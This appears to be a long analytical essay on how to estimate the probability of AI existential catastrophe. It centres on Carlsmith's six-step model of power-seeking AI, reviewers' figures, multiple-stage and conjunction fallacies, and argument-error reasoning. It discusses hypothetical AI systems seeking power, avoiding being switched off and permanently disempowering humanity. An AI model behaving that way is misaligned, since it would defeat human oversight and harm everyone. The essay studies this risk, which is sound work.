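Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand how power over people would help those plans succeed. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability if all earlier steps happen | Probability of getting this far |
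|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look worth using | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
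| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's doubts are largest at steps 3 and 5. He expects perfectly safe systems to be very hard to build, but thinks that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. He also points out that a trillion dollars in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which falls far short of the end of human control.

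Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. The 40% at step 5, for example, applies to a world where dangerous systems are already in use and have done enormous damage. This is easy to forget. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 14% chance overall that AI will cause a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, as Carlsmith's estimates imply. If he enters 14% at step 4 instead of 65%, he counts his doubts about the first three steps twice, and the final answer falls from 5.1% to 1.1%.

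In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he didn't give new figures for the steps. His replies in Nate Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* may explain why it rose. He wrote that he might raise step 5 because he had underestimated how likely people are to lose control altogether in a world where AI has done a trillion dollars of damage. Raising that step alone from 40% to 80% would bring the total to about 10%.

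### How small errors multiply

Raising each of Carlsmith's figures by ten percentage points, with step 6 capped at 100%, gives a final probability of about 13%, and lowering each by ten points gives about 1.6%. The higher result is about eight times the lower, yet few people could say whether step 3 deserves 30%, 40% or 50%. Carlsmith tried his own low and high figures and got results from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

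A ten-point change matters most when a step's probability is low. Moving step 3 from 40% to 50% raises the answer by a quarter, to 6.4%, while moving step 2 from 80% to 90% raises it by only an eighth, to 5.8%.

It is easier to see how errors combine on a logarithmic scale, because taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition:

ln P = ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ln p₃ + ln p₄ + ln p₅ + ln p₆

A figure that is 1.2 times too high adds ln 1.2, or about 0.18, to the total. Suppose errors of this size, in either direction, are typical of the first five steps, and step 6 is right. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the typical error in the total is 0.18 × √5, or about 0.41. That is a factor of 1.5, which gives a range from 3.4% to 7.7%. If one cause pushes all five figures the same way, the errors add up to 0.18 × 5, or 0.91. That is a factor of 2.5, which gives a range from 2.1%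 to 13%.

More generally, if there are *n* steps whose errors on this scale have standard deviation *s*, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the total has a standard deviation of

s × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

The gap between independent and shared errors widens quickly as an argument gets longer. With twenty steps and the same error factor of 1.2 per step, the answer is typically off by a factor of 2.3 if the errors are independent and 38 if they are fully shared.

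Shared errors seem likely here. Someone who has too much faith in governments and companies will probably underestimate the probabilities of steps 3, 4 and 5, since all three depend partly on how carefully people behave. Carlsmith mentions a possible error in the other direction. Most of the people he talks to about AI risk are friends and colleagues who already worry about it, and he expects this has affected his thinking in ways that are hard to correct.

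### The reviewers' answers

Open Philanthropy sent the report to outside reviewers, and twelve of them allowed it to publish their probabilities. These are their figures for the four steps on which they differed most interestingly, and their overall estimates:

| Reviewer | Step 1 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85% | 95% | – | – | above 77% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 65% |
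| Eli Lifland | 65% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 9% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 30% | 95% | 75% | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 0.4% |
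| Anonymous computer scientist | above 99% | – | above 80% | far below 1% | below 0.001% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |

Soares merged the last three steps and gave them a combined probability of 95%. His overall figure is nearly four million times Thorstad's, although eight of the twelve reviewers gave figures between 0.4% and 30%, and the median is about 3%. Some of the spread may come from the wording. In its *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy asked only for rough probabilities on loosely defined claims, and the anonymous computer scientist may have misread step 6.

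Wallace and the software engineer both arrive at 2%, but for very different reasons, which a reader could not learn from that number alone. Wallace doubts that anyone will build APS systems by 2070 or that safe ones would be much harder to build than dangerous ones. If he is wrong on both points, he expects a trillion-dollar failure. The engineer thinks that people will probably build such systems and that safe ones will be much harder to build, but expects warnings and corrections to prevent a failure on that scale. If it became certain tomorrow that such systems would exist by 2070, then by their own figures, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 17% and the engineer's to only 2.5%.

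Thorstad, a philosopher, arrives at his tiny figure mostly by giving low probabilities to steps 3 and 5. In his review he asked for a better argument for instrumental convergence, and so for the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek power. He develops this objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), where he argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of this claim and that none of the leading defences establishes it. If he is right, steps 3 to 5 lose much of their support. But giving step 3 a probability of 0.1% is a much stronger claim than saying that nobody has proved it, because an unproven claim can still be likely.

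In 2023, 21 superforecasters also reviewed the report. Their median estimates for the first three steps were 80%, 90% and 58%, higher than Carlsmith's. Their medians for the last three were 25%, 5% and 40%, far lower than his, and their overall estimate was 1%. They were, if anything, more inclined than Carlsmith to think that people would build dangerous systems, but they disagreed with him about how much harm those systems would do. Carlsmith read their reasons and did not change his mind much. He said this was partly because he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people thought the risk was lower than he did.

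### Does splitting a claim make it look less likely?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that Carlsmith's kind of calculation tends to produce low probabilities whatever the subject. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the website Arbital, illustrates his argument with a political forecast. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

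Arbital concedes that the 2% may have been a reasonable figure in 2015. The mistake was more likely in the later stages. A candidate who has got through four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so Silver's fifth and sixth probabilities should have been higher.

Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 25% chance that AI is hard to control. Each of five steps towards disaster has a 90% chance of happening if it is, and a 30% chance if it isn't. Before anything happens, each step looks 45% likely, and someone who multiplies five 45% chances together gets 1.8%. But every step that happens is evidence that AI is hard to control, so the chance of each step, given the earlier ones, rises from 45% to 60%, 75%, 84% and 88%. The product of these is 15%, about eight times the estimate made without this evidence.

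Carlsmith's probabilities do not rise like this, and Soares suspects that they should. Soares adds that people who want to look reasonably uncertain tend to give middling probabilities. If they give about 50% at each of *n* steps, the final estimate will be near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. He notes that Carlsmith's 5% is between these two figures, close to their geometric mean.

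Carlsmith had tried to guard against this by restating his argument in three steps, giving them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is 4.6%, almost the same as before, though it should be clearly higher if Soares's theory is right. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it appears, because Carlsmith already knew his first answer and was trying to be consistent. Soares's own estimate changed from 77% with three steps to about 69% with six.

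The essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* provides a little more evidence on the size of the effect. For it, 42 people interested in AI risk gave a probability for each of six similar steps, assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence. They also estimated the risk of catastrophe directly. The direct estimates averaged 23.2%, while the averages for the steps multiplied to 18.7%. Among the 14 who considered themselves experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Splitting the question therefore lowered the answer by a fifth to a quarter. The same people answered both versions, so some may have adjusted one answer to fit the other, and the true effect could be larger. It would have to be much larger to explain the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%, most of which comes from disagreement about the steps themselves.

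The programmer Jeff Kaufman defends the method. Yudkowsky had cited his estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) will work as an example of its misuse. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replies that his probabilities were conditional, and that two supposed failures are not enough to condemn a common technique. Businesses use it to predict how many visitors to a website will buy something, and he thinks they do much better this way than by guessing the final rate. Businesses can check each step against thousands of past customers, which nobody can do for AI catastrophe, but his reply does show that multiplying steps is not a mistake in itself.

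Carlsmith replies to Soares that some claims do require several things to happen. His example is being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. Nobody should assign that a higher probability just because they worry about using too many steps. He thinks the case for AI catastrophe has at least three separate parts: someone builds very capable AI, making it safe is hard, and people fail to do so. How hard the technical problem is and how soon AI arrives seem to him largely unrelated. If they are, learning about one should not much change an estimate of the other.

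### Counting routes instead of steps

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability of a single route to disaster, and there may be others. For example, a laboratory might release a power-seeking system by accident, even if the system did not look worth using. Carlsmith acknowledges that there may be other routes and calls his 5% a lower bound.

If there are several independent routes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is

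1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

Five independent routes to catastrophe at 5% each give a total probability of about 23%, and ten give about 40%. Assuming independence overstates the total if the routes tend to occur together. The total for five routes can be anywhere from 5%, if they all occur in exactly the same circumstances, to 25%, if no two can occur together.

The effect on Carlsmith's figure depends on how many routes to catastrophe his six steps leave out. He added a percentage point or two for them. He told Soares that he did not think they accounted for close to half of the risk from power-seeking AI, and that even if they did account for half, including them would only double his answer. His view that the steps miss little seems right for the later ones, since almost any scenario in which AI permanently takes power would involve a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith deliberately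 excluded other kinds of disaster, such as people using AI to kill millions.

Soares wants people to try listing the steps to survival as well. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and researchers who take safety seriously and are good at it. Someone who assigns these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gets a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares says the numbers are not his own and are only meant to show how the choice of steps can decide the answer.

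Carlsmith makes the strong objection that people might survive without all three. Suppose they would survive half the time if at least one of the three were missing. The chance of survival is then 22.5% plus half of the remaining 77.5%, or about 61%. The same test applies to any list of steps towards doom, where we should check whether each step must happen or only makes doom more likely.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that lists of routes to catastrophe can mislead as badly as lists of steps. Anyone who wants a frightening total can keep adding routes and giving each a modest probability. Twenty independent routes at 5% each give a 64% chance of at least one happening.

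Psychologists have found that people misjudge both kinds of list. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about social justice. Most people said she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Professional forecasters also made this mistake, called the *conjunction fallacy*. One group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations between the Soviet Union and the United States would then break down. Their estimate was over three times what a similar group gave for the break in relations alone.

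The conjunction fallacy is a reason to distrust someone's judgment of a detailed AI catastrophe story as a whole, because each new detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to be true. Going through the steps one at a time makes this harder to overlook.

The other finding is that people give a possibility a higher probability after someone *unpacks* it into cases. In an experiment that Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, people put the chance that a random death was from natural causes at 58%. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. A long list of ways AI could kill everyone will probably inflate the total in the same way. But Carlsmith's six steps may inflate the probability of survival, because at each step a person thinks of reasons why disaster might not happen. Yudkowsky called Kaufman's cryonics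 estimate an unpacking trick of this kind.

The two findings suggest that a reader should be more suspicious of an author who has listed only the steps to catastrophe, or only the routes to it. An estimate deserves more trust if it stays about the same when its author tries both, provided the author did not know in advance what number to aim for. Neither finding shows whether 5% is too high or too low.

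### Putting a range on every step

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* replaces the single figure for each step with a spread of possible values, because its writer thinks single figures hide the most important result. A computer picks a value for each step from its spread, multiplies the values, records the answer, and repeats this many times. The method comes from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why humans have seen no sign of alien civilisations.

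The essay takes its spreads from the survey answers and reports a central estimate of 1.6%. About a third of the simulated results are below 1%, and about 8% are above 35%. The essay concludes that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

Multiplying the probabilities of many uncertain steps gives mostly low answers, because a single low step makes the whole product low, while a high product needs every step to be high. Suppose each of six steps is equally likely to have a probability of 30% or 90%. If the steps are unrelated, the average answer is 4.7%, but the median is only 2%. In about two thirds of cases the risk is 2% or less, while in one case out of 64 every step is 90% likely and the risk is 53%. The risk is therefore probably below average, but this doesn't reduce the average, which already includes the low cases.

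The main objection to the essay is about which average to use. The 1.6% is a geometric mean of the odds, while the ordinary average of the same simulated risks is 9.65%. One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum explained the difference with a bet. Suppose a risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, so the overall chance of the event is 25%. A bet that pays £80 if it happens and costs £20 if it doesn't would earn £5 on average. Someone using the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 9%, would expect to lose £11 and would wrongly turn the bet down.

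The critic seems right that someone unsure which of several worlds they live in should bet using the ordinary average. The essay's writer defends the geometric mean by pointing out that the essay's spreads come from different people's opinions, and a geometric mean can be a sensible way to combine those. But the writer then treats the opinions as a range of worlds we might live in, and for that purpose the ordinary average, 9.65%, is the better summary. The writer considers the choice secondary and says that no single average can represent the whole spread.

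The simulation's result also depends on whether a high probability at one step tends to come with high probabilities at the others. In the example with 30% and 90%, suppose that either all six steps have the high value or all six have the low one. The risk is then either 53% or under 0.1%, and the average rises from 4.7% to 27%. The estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers give some reason to expect this pattern. The four who put step 3 between 70% and 80% all put step 5 above 60%, and of the six who gave lower figures for step 3, only Wallace put step 5 above 50%. A simulation that combines one person's optimism at step 3 with another's pessimism at step 5 will include too few cases where everything goes wrong.

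It is also unclear what it means for the "true" risk to be below 3%, since the catastrophe will either happen or not. Carlsmith told Soares that he generally dislikes putting probabilities on his own probabilities, but suggested treating them as predictions of what he would believe after thinking for much longer. On that reading, the essay predicts that more research will probably lower people's estimates, with a small chance of raising them a lot. This is useful to know, but it is equally consistent with overall estimates of 1.6% and nearly 10%.

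### Lower answers and wider disagreement

Adding a step to an argument can lower the probability of its conclusion, and it can also give readers something new to disagree about. These two effects are easy to confuse.

A step lowers an argument's final probability only if it adds a new requirement, and a new requirement can never raise it. Carlsmith could split his 40% at step 5 into a 50% chance that AI overpowers one large country and an 80% chance that the rest of the world then follows. The argument would have seven steps, but the answer would still be 5.1%. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides much the same case into four claims, so the number of steps is partly a choice of presentation.

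Whether an extra step increases disagreement depends on the probabilities readers give it. If everyone gives the new step 50%, everyone's estimate halves and the ratio between the highest and lowest estimates stays the same. If one reader gives it 90% and another 10%, the ratio of the initially more worried reader's estimate to the other's grows ninefold if the more worried reader gave the 90%, and falls to a ninth of what it was if the less worried reader did.

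These disagreements remain even when an argument has fewer steps. When Hinton gives 10% to 20% as a gut feeling, a listener who disagrees cannot tell whether the dispute is over when powerful AI will arrive, how hard it is to control, or how well people will respond. Carlsmith makes the related point that using very few steps can hide how many assumptions an argument depends on.

Carlsmith's 5% estimate is therefore more useful to a sceptical reader than most such estimates, even though he calls it unstable and tells people to hold it lightly. A reader who is certain that people will build APS systems by 2070 can change step 1 to 100% and get an overall estimate of 7.9%. One who accepts Thorstad's 0.1% for step 3 but keeps Carlsmith's other numbers gets about one in 8,000. Each knows which claim to investigate next, though both still trust Carlsmith to have chosen the right steps.

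## Allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong

*Argument error* is the possibility that the reasoning behind an estimate is mistaken. If Carlsmith chose the wrong steps or connected them badly, assigning better probabilities to those steps won't correct the mistake, so a reader has to allow for argument error separately.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, do this with a standard rule of probability. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

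P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The argument gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. To get an overall probability, the reader also has to estimate how likely the argument is to be sound and how likely catastrophe would be if it isn't. "Sound" here means good enough to rely on, as Newton's theory of gravity is for predicting where an asteroid will go, even though the theory isn't strictly true.

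Suppose an argument concludes that there is a 50% chance of an AI catastrophe. A reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the argument is sound, and would put the risk at 1% if it is not. His overall estimate should be 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 1%, or about 11%. If he thinks there is only a 5% chance that the argument is sound, his estimate should be about 3.5%, which is still more than three times the 1% he would give without it.

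P(X | not A) is the number people most often get wrong. Refuting an argument for catastrophe doesn't rule out catastrophe, so this number should be whatever the reader's other evidence supports, which is rarely zero. Using zero in the example would do little harm, because it only lowers the result from 11% to 10%, but the same mistake does much more harm when the argument is for safety.

The formula also applies to an argument's conclusion, which may differ from its author's overall belief. Hinton's 10% to 20% already allows for other people's opinions, so a reader who lowers it further because Hinton might be wrong is largely repeating a correction he has already made.

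### Arguments that the risk is tiny

Ord and his co-authors devised their method for very low risk estimates. Suppose someone argues that the risk of an AI catastrophe is one in a million. A reader thinks the argument is excellent, with only a 1% chance of a serious mistake, but would put the risk at 1% if the argument were mistaken. The total is 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about one in ten thousand. That is a hundred times the argument's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake. If the argument's figure were one in a billion instead, the total would hardly change.

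According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would make a black hole that destroys the Earth. The chance that physicists have misunderstood something must be far larger than that, so almost all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that they are wrong.

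Even experts make serious mistakes about dangerous technology. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Ord and colleagues also describe a safety analysis for an earlier accelerator in New York, which put the risk of turning the Earth into an exotic kind of matter at less than two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

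The analysis did have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space had never destroyed the Earth, but nobody would be here to notice if they had. The accelerator had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected limit on the risk was even lower, at one in a trillion per year. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, which is another reason to keep P(X | not A) separate from P(A).

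Independent arguments reduce the chance of error. If three arguments for safety each have a 1% chance of failing, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. Optimists about AI also have several arguments: people could switch off a dangerous AI, it would have no reason to harm them, and it would need them to run the physical world. But the first and third could easily fail together, since an AI clever enough to avoid being switched off might also be clever enough to manage without human help.

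The formula can also test a person's overall estimate, which can't be lower than the chance that their reasoning is wrong multiplied by the risk if it is. The median superforecaster in the XPT put the risk of extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million. To hold that estimate while believing the risk is 1% if her reasoning is wrong, she would have to be at least 99.99% sure of her reasoning. She could fairly answer that 1% is much too high for such an early deadline. If she replaced the 1% with one in 10,000, she would need to be only 99% sure.

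The same reasoning applies to very high estimates. Yudkowsky puts the risk above 95%. Someone who shares this estimate but would put the risk at 50% if his arguments were wrong must be at least 90% sure that the arguments are sound, even assuming that catastrophe is certain if they are.

### Doubting an argument without finding the mistake

Readers often put little trust in an argument even though they can't say what is wrong with it. This is sometimes reasonable, even if it can look stubborn, partly because of how arguments reach them.

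Suppose a hundred people look for arguments that AI will kill everyone. Each has a 6% chance of finding a persuasive one if the danger is real and a 3% chance if it isn't. If only one person looked, finding a persuasive argument would double the odds that the danger is real. But with a hundred people looking, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.8% if the danger is real and 95% if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.05. A reader who hears just the best argument, and can't check it, learns almost nothing about whether the danger is real. He would learn more from knowing how many of the hundred succeeded, since he should expect about six if the danger is real and three if it isn't.

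The side that searches harder for arguments will have better ones than the evidence justifies. For years, people worried about AI probably did most of the searching, because few others thought the subject deserved a reply. Now that AI companies have so much to lose, arguments that AI is safe deserve some of the same suspicion. Ord and colleagues note that people modelling a poorly understood risk tend to find what they hope for, whether that is safety or danger.

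Persuasiveness also depends on who is arguing. In Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander describes a friend who complained that people lack the basic skill of believing valid arguments. Alexander agreed at first but later decided that teaching this skill would be a terrible idea. He thinks he could easily out-argue the average uneducated person. Someone who believed every argument they couldn't answer would end up with the views of the best debater they had met. Psychologists use "learned helplessness" for giving up after repeated failure, and Alexander uses it for giving up on judging arguments by how convincing they sound.

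Alexander still makes arguments about AI. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, he reasons that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point AI will pass human intelligence. He says he needs nothing more complicated than this to answer Pinker's doubts about superintelligence. An argument this short leaves little room for a hidden mistake, although it assumes that progress continues. It also doesn't show that AI would cause extinction. A reader could accept all of it and still agree with the software engineer who reviewed Carlsmith's report and expected powerful AI, but thought people would correct its failures in time.

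### One long chain against many rough considerations

Another reason to distrust an argument with no visible flaw is that it may be the only support for its conclusion. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, develops this idea in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). In *sequence thinking*, a person makes a best guess at each step of a single model and accepts whatever follows. In *cluster thinking*, she considers a decision from several rough perspectives and limits the weight she gives to any uncertain one.

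Karnofsky imagines choosing between a charity that vaccinates children and one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker cuts his estimate of the space charity's value by 95% because it is speculative, and then by 75%, 80% and 95% for other doubts. These cuts divide the estimate by 8,000, but the imagined benefit is so large that the space charity still ranks higher. A cluster thinker counts that calculation as one weak point in the space charity's favour. She chooses the vaccine charity because expert opinion, the quality of the organisation and the record of similar charities all support it.

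Karnofsky also cites the economist Robin Hanson, who listed ten claims that together supported signing up for cryonics and gave each a probability between 50% and 80%. If one of those probabilities should have been one in 100,000, or if Hanson had forgotten a condition that unlikely, his overall estimate would be far too high, however careful he had been about the rest. Karnofsky therefore isn't much persuaded when someone shows that an argument has no obvious flaw. He wants reasons to think his view would stay the same if he learned more.

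This is a good reason not to rely on Carlsmith's chain of steps alone. But the other considerations aren't all reassuring. Most predictions of the end of the world have failed, and most AI researchers don't expect extinction. However, many researchers take the possibility seriously, forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and people have never had to control something more capable than themselves.

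Karnofsky thinks that correcting mistakes in a long argument usually brings its conclusion closer to common sense. This is convincing for a plan like cryonics, which needs every step to go right. It is less clear for a disaster, because an author may have left out other ways it could happen as well as things that could prevent it.

Karnofsky presents cluster thinking as a way of making decisions, and does not claim that it leads to correct beliefs. He says that it does not turn uncertain probabilities into very low ones. A reader who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million because the case for it seems speculative can't cite him in support.

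### Numbers that nobody can inspect

David Thorstad, who gave the lowest estimate among Carlsmith's reviewers, objects to one way that authors respond to doubts like these. When critics challenge a claim, its defenders often reply that even a 1% probability is enough because so much is at stake. Thorstad calls this the nontrivial probability gambit. It adds hardly any evidence, and it replaces an argument that critics could examine with a judgement that they can't. He thinks that anyone who gives a surprising claim a substantial probability should support it with extensive argument.

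The formula for argument error makes it easy for an author to keep a worrying estimate after losing the argument for it. When a critic finds a hole in the case for catastrophe, the author can ask whether the critic would still give catastrophe a 1% chance, and the critic may agree.

Thorstad's complaint also applies to the calculation that raised one in a million to one in ten thousand. It assumed a 1% chance that the argument is wrong and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it is, and both numbers were invented. If the second were one in a thousand, the answer would be about one in 90,000. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what the risk would be if a safety argument failed. They answer the charge that their method would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, by pointing out that nobody knows of a way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to it seems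 just as dangerous. AI differs from a pencil because people have described ways it might cause a catastrophe, though these are disputed.

But very low estimates can be just as hard to inspect. Thorstad's answers to Carlsmith's questions multiply to 0.00002%. Suppose that were his overall estimate, and he thought Carlsmith's 5% would be about right if his own reasoning were mistaken. He would then have to be 99.9996% sure of his reasoning. He might reply that the risk would be far below 5% even if his reasoning were mistaken, but he would need to give readers an argument for that too.

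### When no warning can get through

A reader who discounts every alarming argument by the same amount can't take account of how well each one survives scrutiny. Suppose he decides never to put more than 20% trust in an argument for AI catastrophe, and would otherwise put the chance of catastrophe at 1%. If someone produced an argument that, if correct, made catastrophe certain, his estimate would rise only to about 21%. It would stay there no matter how many experts checked the argument and found no mistake.

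*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with those before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail. NASA launched anyway, and all seven people on board died. The engineers had no large statistical trials to support their warning, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that experts assessing risks often have to rely on rough, disputed judgements like theirs.

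The comparison is limited because the engineers had seen damaged seals after earlier flights and could point to the part that would fail, while researchers worried about superintelligence have no earlier cases to examine. Still, the managers failed to give the engineers' reasons the weight they deserved, and applying a fixed discount repeats that mistake.

It would be better to adjust the discount as the argument is tested. A reader might start at 5% trust and raise it if capable critics look for a flaw and fail, or if someone reaches the same conclusion from different assumptions. The reader should lower it if defenders keep changing the argument to rescue the conclusion, and should treat arguments that AI is safe the same way.

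### Alarm that a reader can see coming

In an essay on predictable updating, Carlsmith argues that someone who expects future evidence to alarm them should be alarmed already. He is objecting to people who put off judging these arguments until they can see what powerful AI is like.

His reasoning follows from the rule that applied to Eve in the cyberattack example, that today's estimate must equal the weighted average of the possible later estimates. Suppose someone puts the risk at 1% but thinks there is a 30% chance that she will say 10% after seeing the AI systems of 2035. Those cases alone contribute 3% to the average, so she should already say at least 3%. In general, nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their estimate will double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold.

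People break this rule because something they expect can still feel new when it happens. When Carlsmith first heard about AI risk, in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later accepted the argument intellectually, but at a gut level he still expected life to go on as normal. Ten years later, he read about an experiment in which 25 AI characters in a simulated world held a Valentine's Day party. He instinctively found it more plausible that we might live in a simulation ourselves, although he had already been confident that someone would build such a thing.

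A person can reasonably think she will probably become more worried later. Suppose she sees an 80% chance of superintelligence by 2040 and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it arrives, and ignores other risks. Her estimate today is 4%. It will probably rise to 5% when superintelligence arrives, but there is a 20% chance that superintelligence doesn't arrive and her estimate falls to zero, which balances the likely rise. That rise is small, and it can't justify saying 0.1% today while expecting to say 10% later.

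This is a strong objection to waiting for more impressive AI before worrying. Someone who already expects AI to outperform scientists shouldn't become much more worried when it does, unless this happens sooner or the AI behaves worse than she expected. But the rule assumes that the later reaction will be reasonable. A person who expects to panic can discount the panic in advance if she can explain why it would be a mistake. Future evidence might also be reassuring, such as very capable systems behaving well for years.

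### Gowers and the layers of argument

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes working through these arguments as an outsider. Jacob Tsimerman, who announced after winning a Fields Medal in 2026 that he was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety, later asked Gowers to join the scientific advisory panel of his new institute. Gowers says he agreed because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He had always been more anxious about climate change.

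Gowers divides debates like this into layers. The first layer is the arguments that occur to people when they start thinking about a subject, the second is the usual replies, the third is the replies to those, and so on. He finds it disheartening when people who deny climate change repeat a first-layer argument whose answer is easy to look up, and he realised that he had been doing much the same about AI.

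In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky. It was never released, probably, he thinks, because he offered little more than first-layer arguments. His main argument was that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill everyone. A common reply is that a chess program will take your queen whether or not it really wants to win. A sceptic can answer that a chess program never tries to stop anyone from unplugging it. Someone worried about AI will then say that a chess program has no information about being unplugged, whereas the systems in Carlsmith's argument would understand how people could stop them.

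A reader's trust in the argument may rise or fall with each reply she reads, so her final estimate can depend on when she stops reading. Nobody can follow every dispute to the end, but she can at least look up the best answer to the objection that first convinced her. Ord and his co-authors suggest a more organised version, in which one team assesses a risk, another tries to show that the danger is real, and each criticises the other in turn.

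Gowers also says he had avoided the subject because he worried that if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years, he couldn't look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to prevent it. He had once put off reading Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* because people told him it would turn him into a vegetarian. This kind of reluctance gives reassuring arguments an advantage unrelated to their quality, since a reader who accepts them can carry on as before. Other people have the opposite motive, because they have built their careers or friendships around the danger. Gowers eventually read Yudkowsky and Soares's book within 24 hours and found it better than he had expected, though he says he is still far too uncertain to persuade anyone of any particular position.

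## Whether deep uncertainty can be expressed as one number

Gowers says he is too uncertain to persuade anyone, and many people who are that uncertain refuse to give a number. Some argue that no such number exists, because they define probability as how often something happens over many trials, and humanity can only die out once.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks arguments about AI risk into chains of claims, records two speakers who argue, roughly, that nobody can validly assign a probability to AI catastrophe. They say a valid probability needs earlier occurrences and a known mechanism, and that AI catastrophe has neither.

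This rule would forbid many estimates that people need. In spring 2011, American officials debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. They had no series of similar cases to count, but President Obama still had to decide whether to send soldiers. In *War and Chance*, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman argues that such estimates can be coherent and useful, and that sound choices sometimes require them. It is also hard to say which events are unique, because every election is unique if you describe it in enough detail.

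### Alexander and his critics

Scott Alexander makes a similar case in Astral Codex Ten. He imagines the head of an expert team reporting that people are very unlikely to reach Mars by 2050. "Very unlikely" also describes reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then, though only Andromeda would require completely new physics. Alexander argues that giving a number, such as 5%, would be simpler than inventing phrases to convey these differences.

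Alexander also argues that good forecasters' numbers are useful. If Samotsvety says there is a 17% chance that a president will be impeached, an oil trader will do better in the long run by using 17% than by picking a number at random. He suggests that anyone with a philosophical objection to calling this a probability could call it a "shmrobability" and use it in exactly the same way.

The argument about clarity applies to AI as well as to Mars, but the argument about usefulness depends on a record of similar forecasts, which nobody has for extinction.

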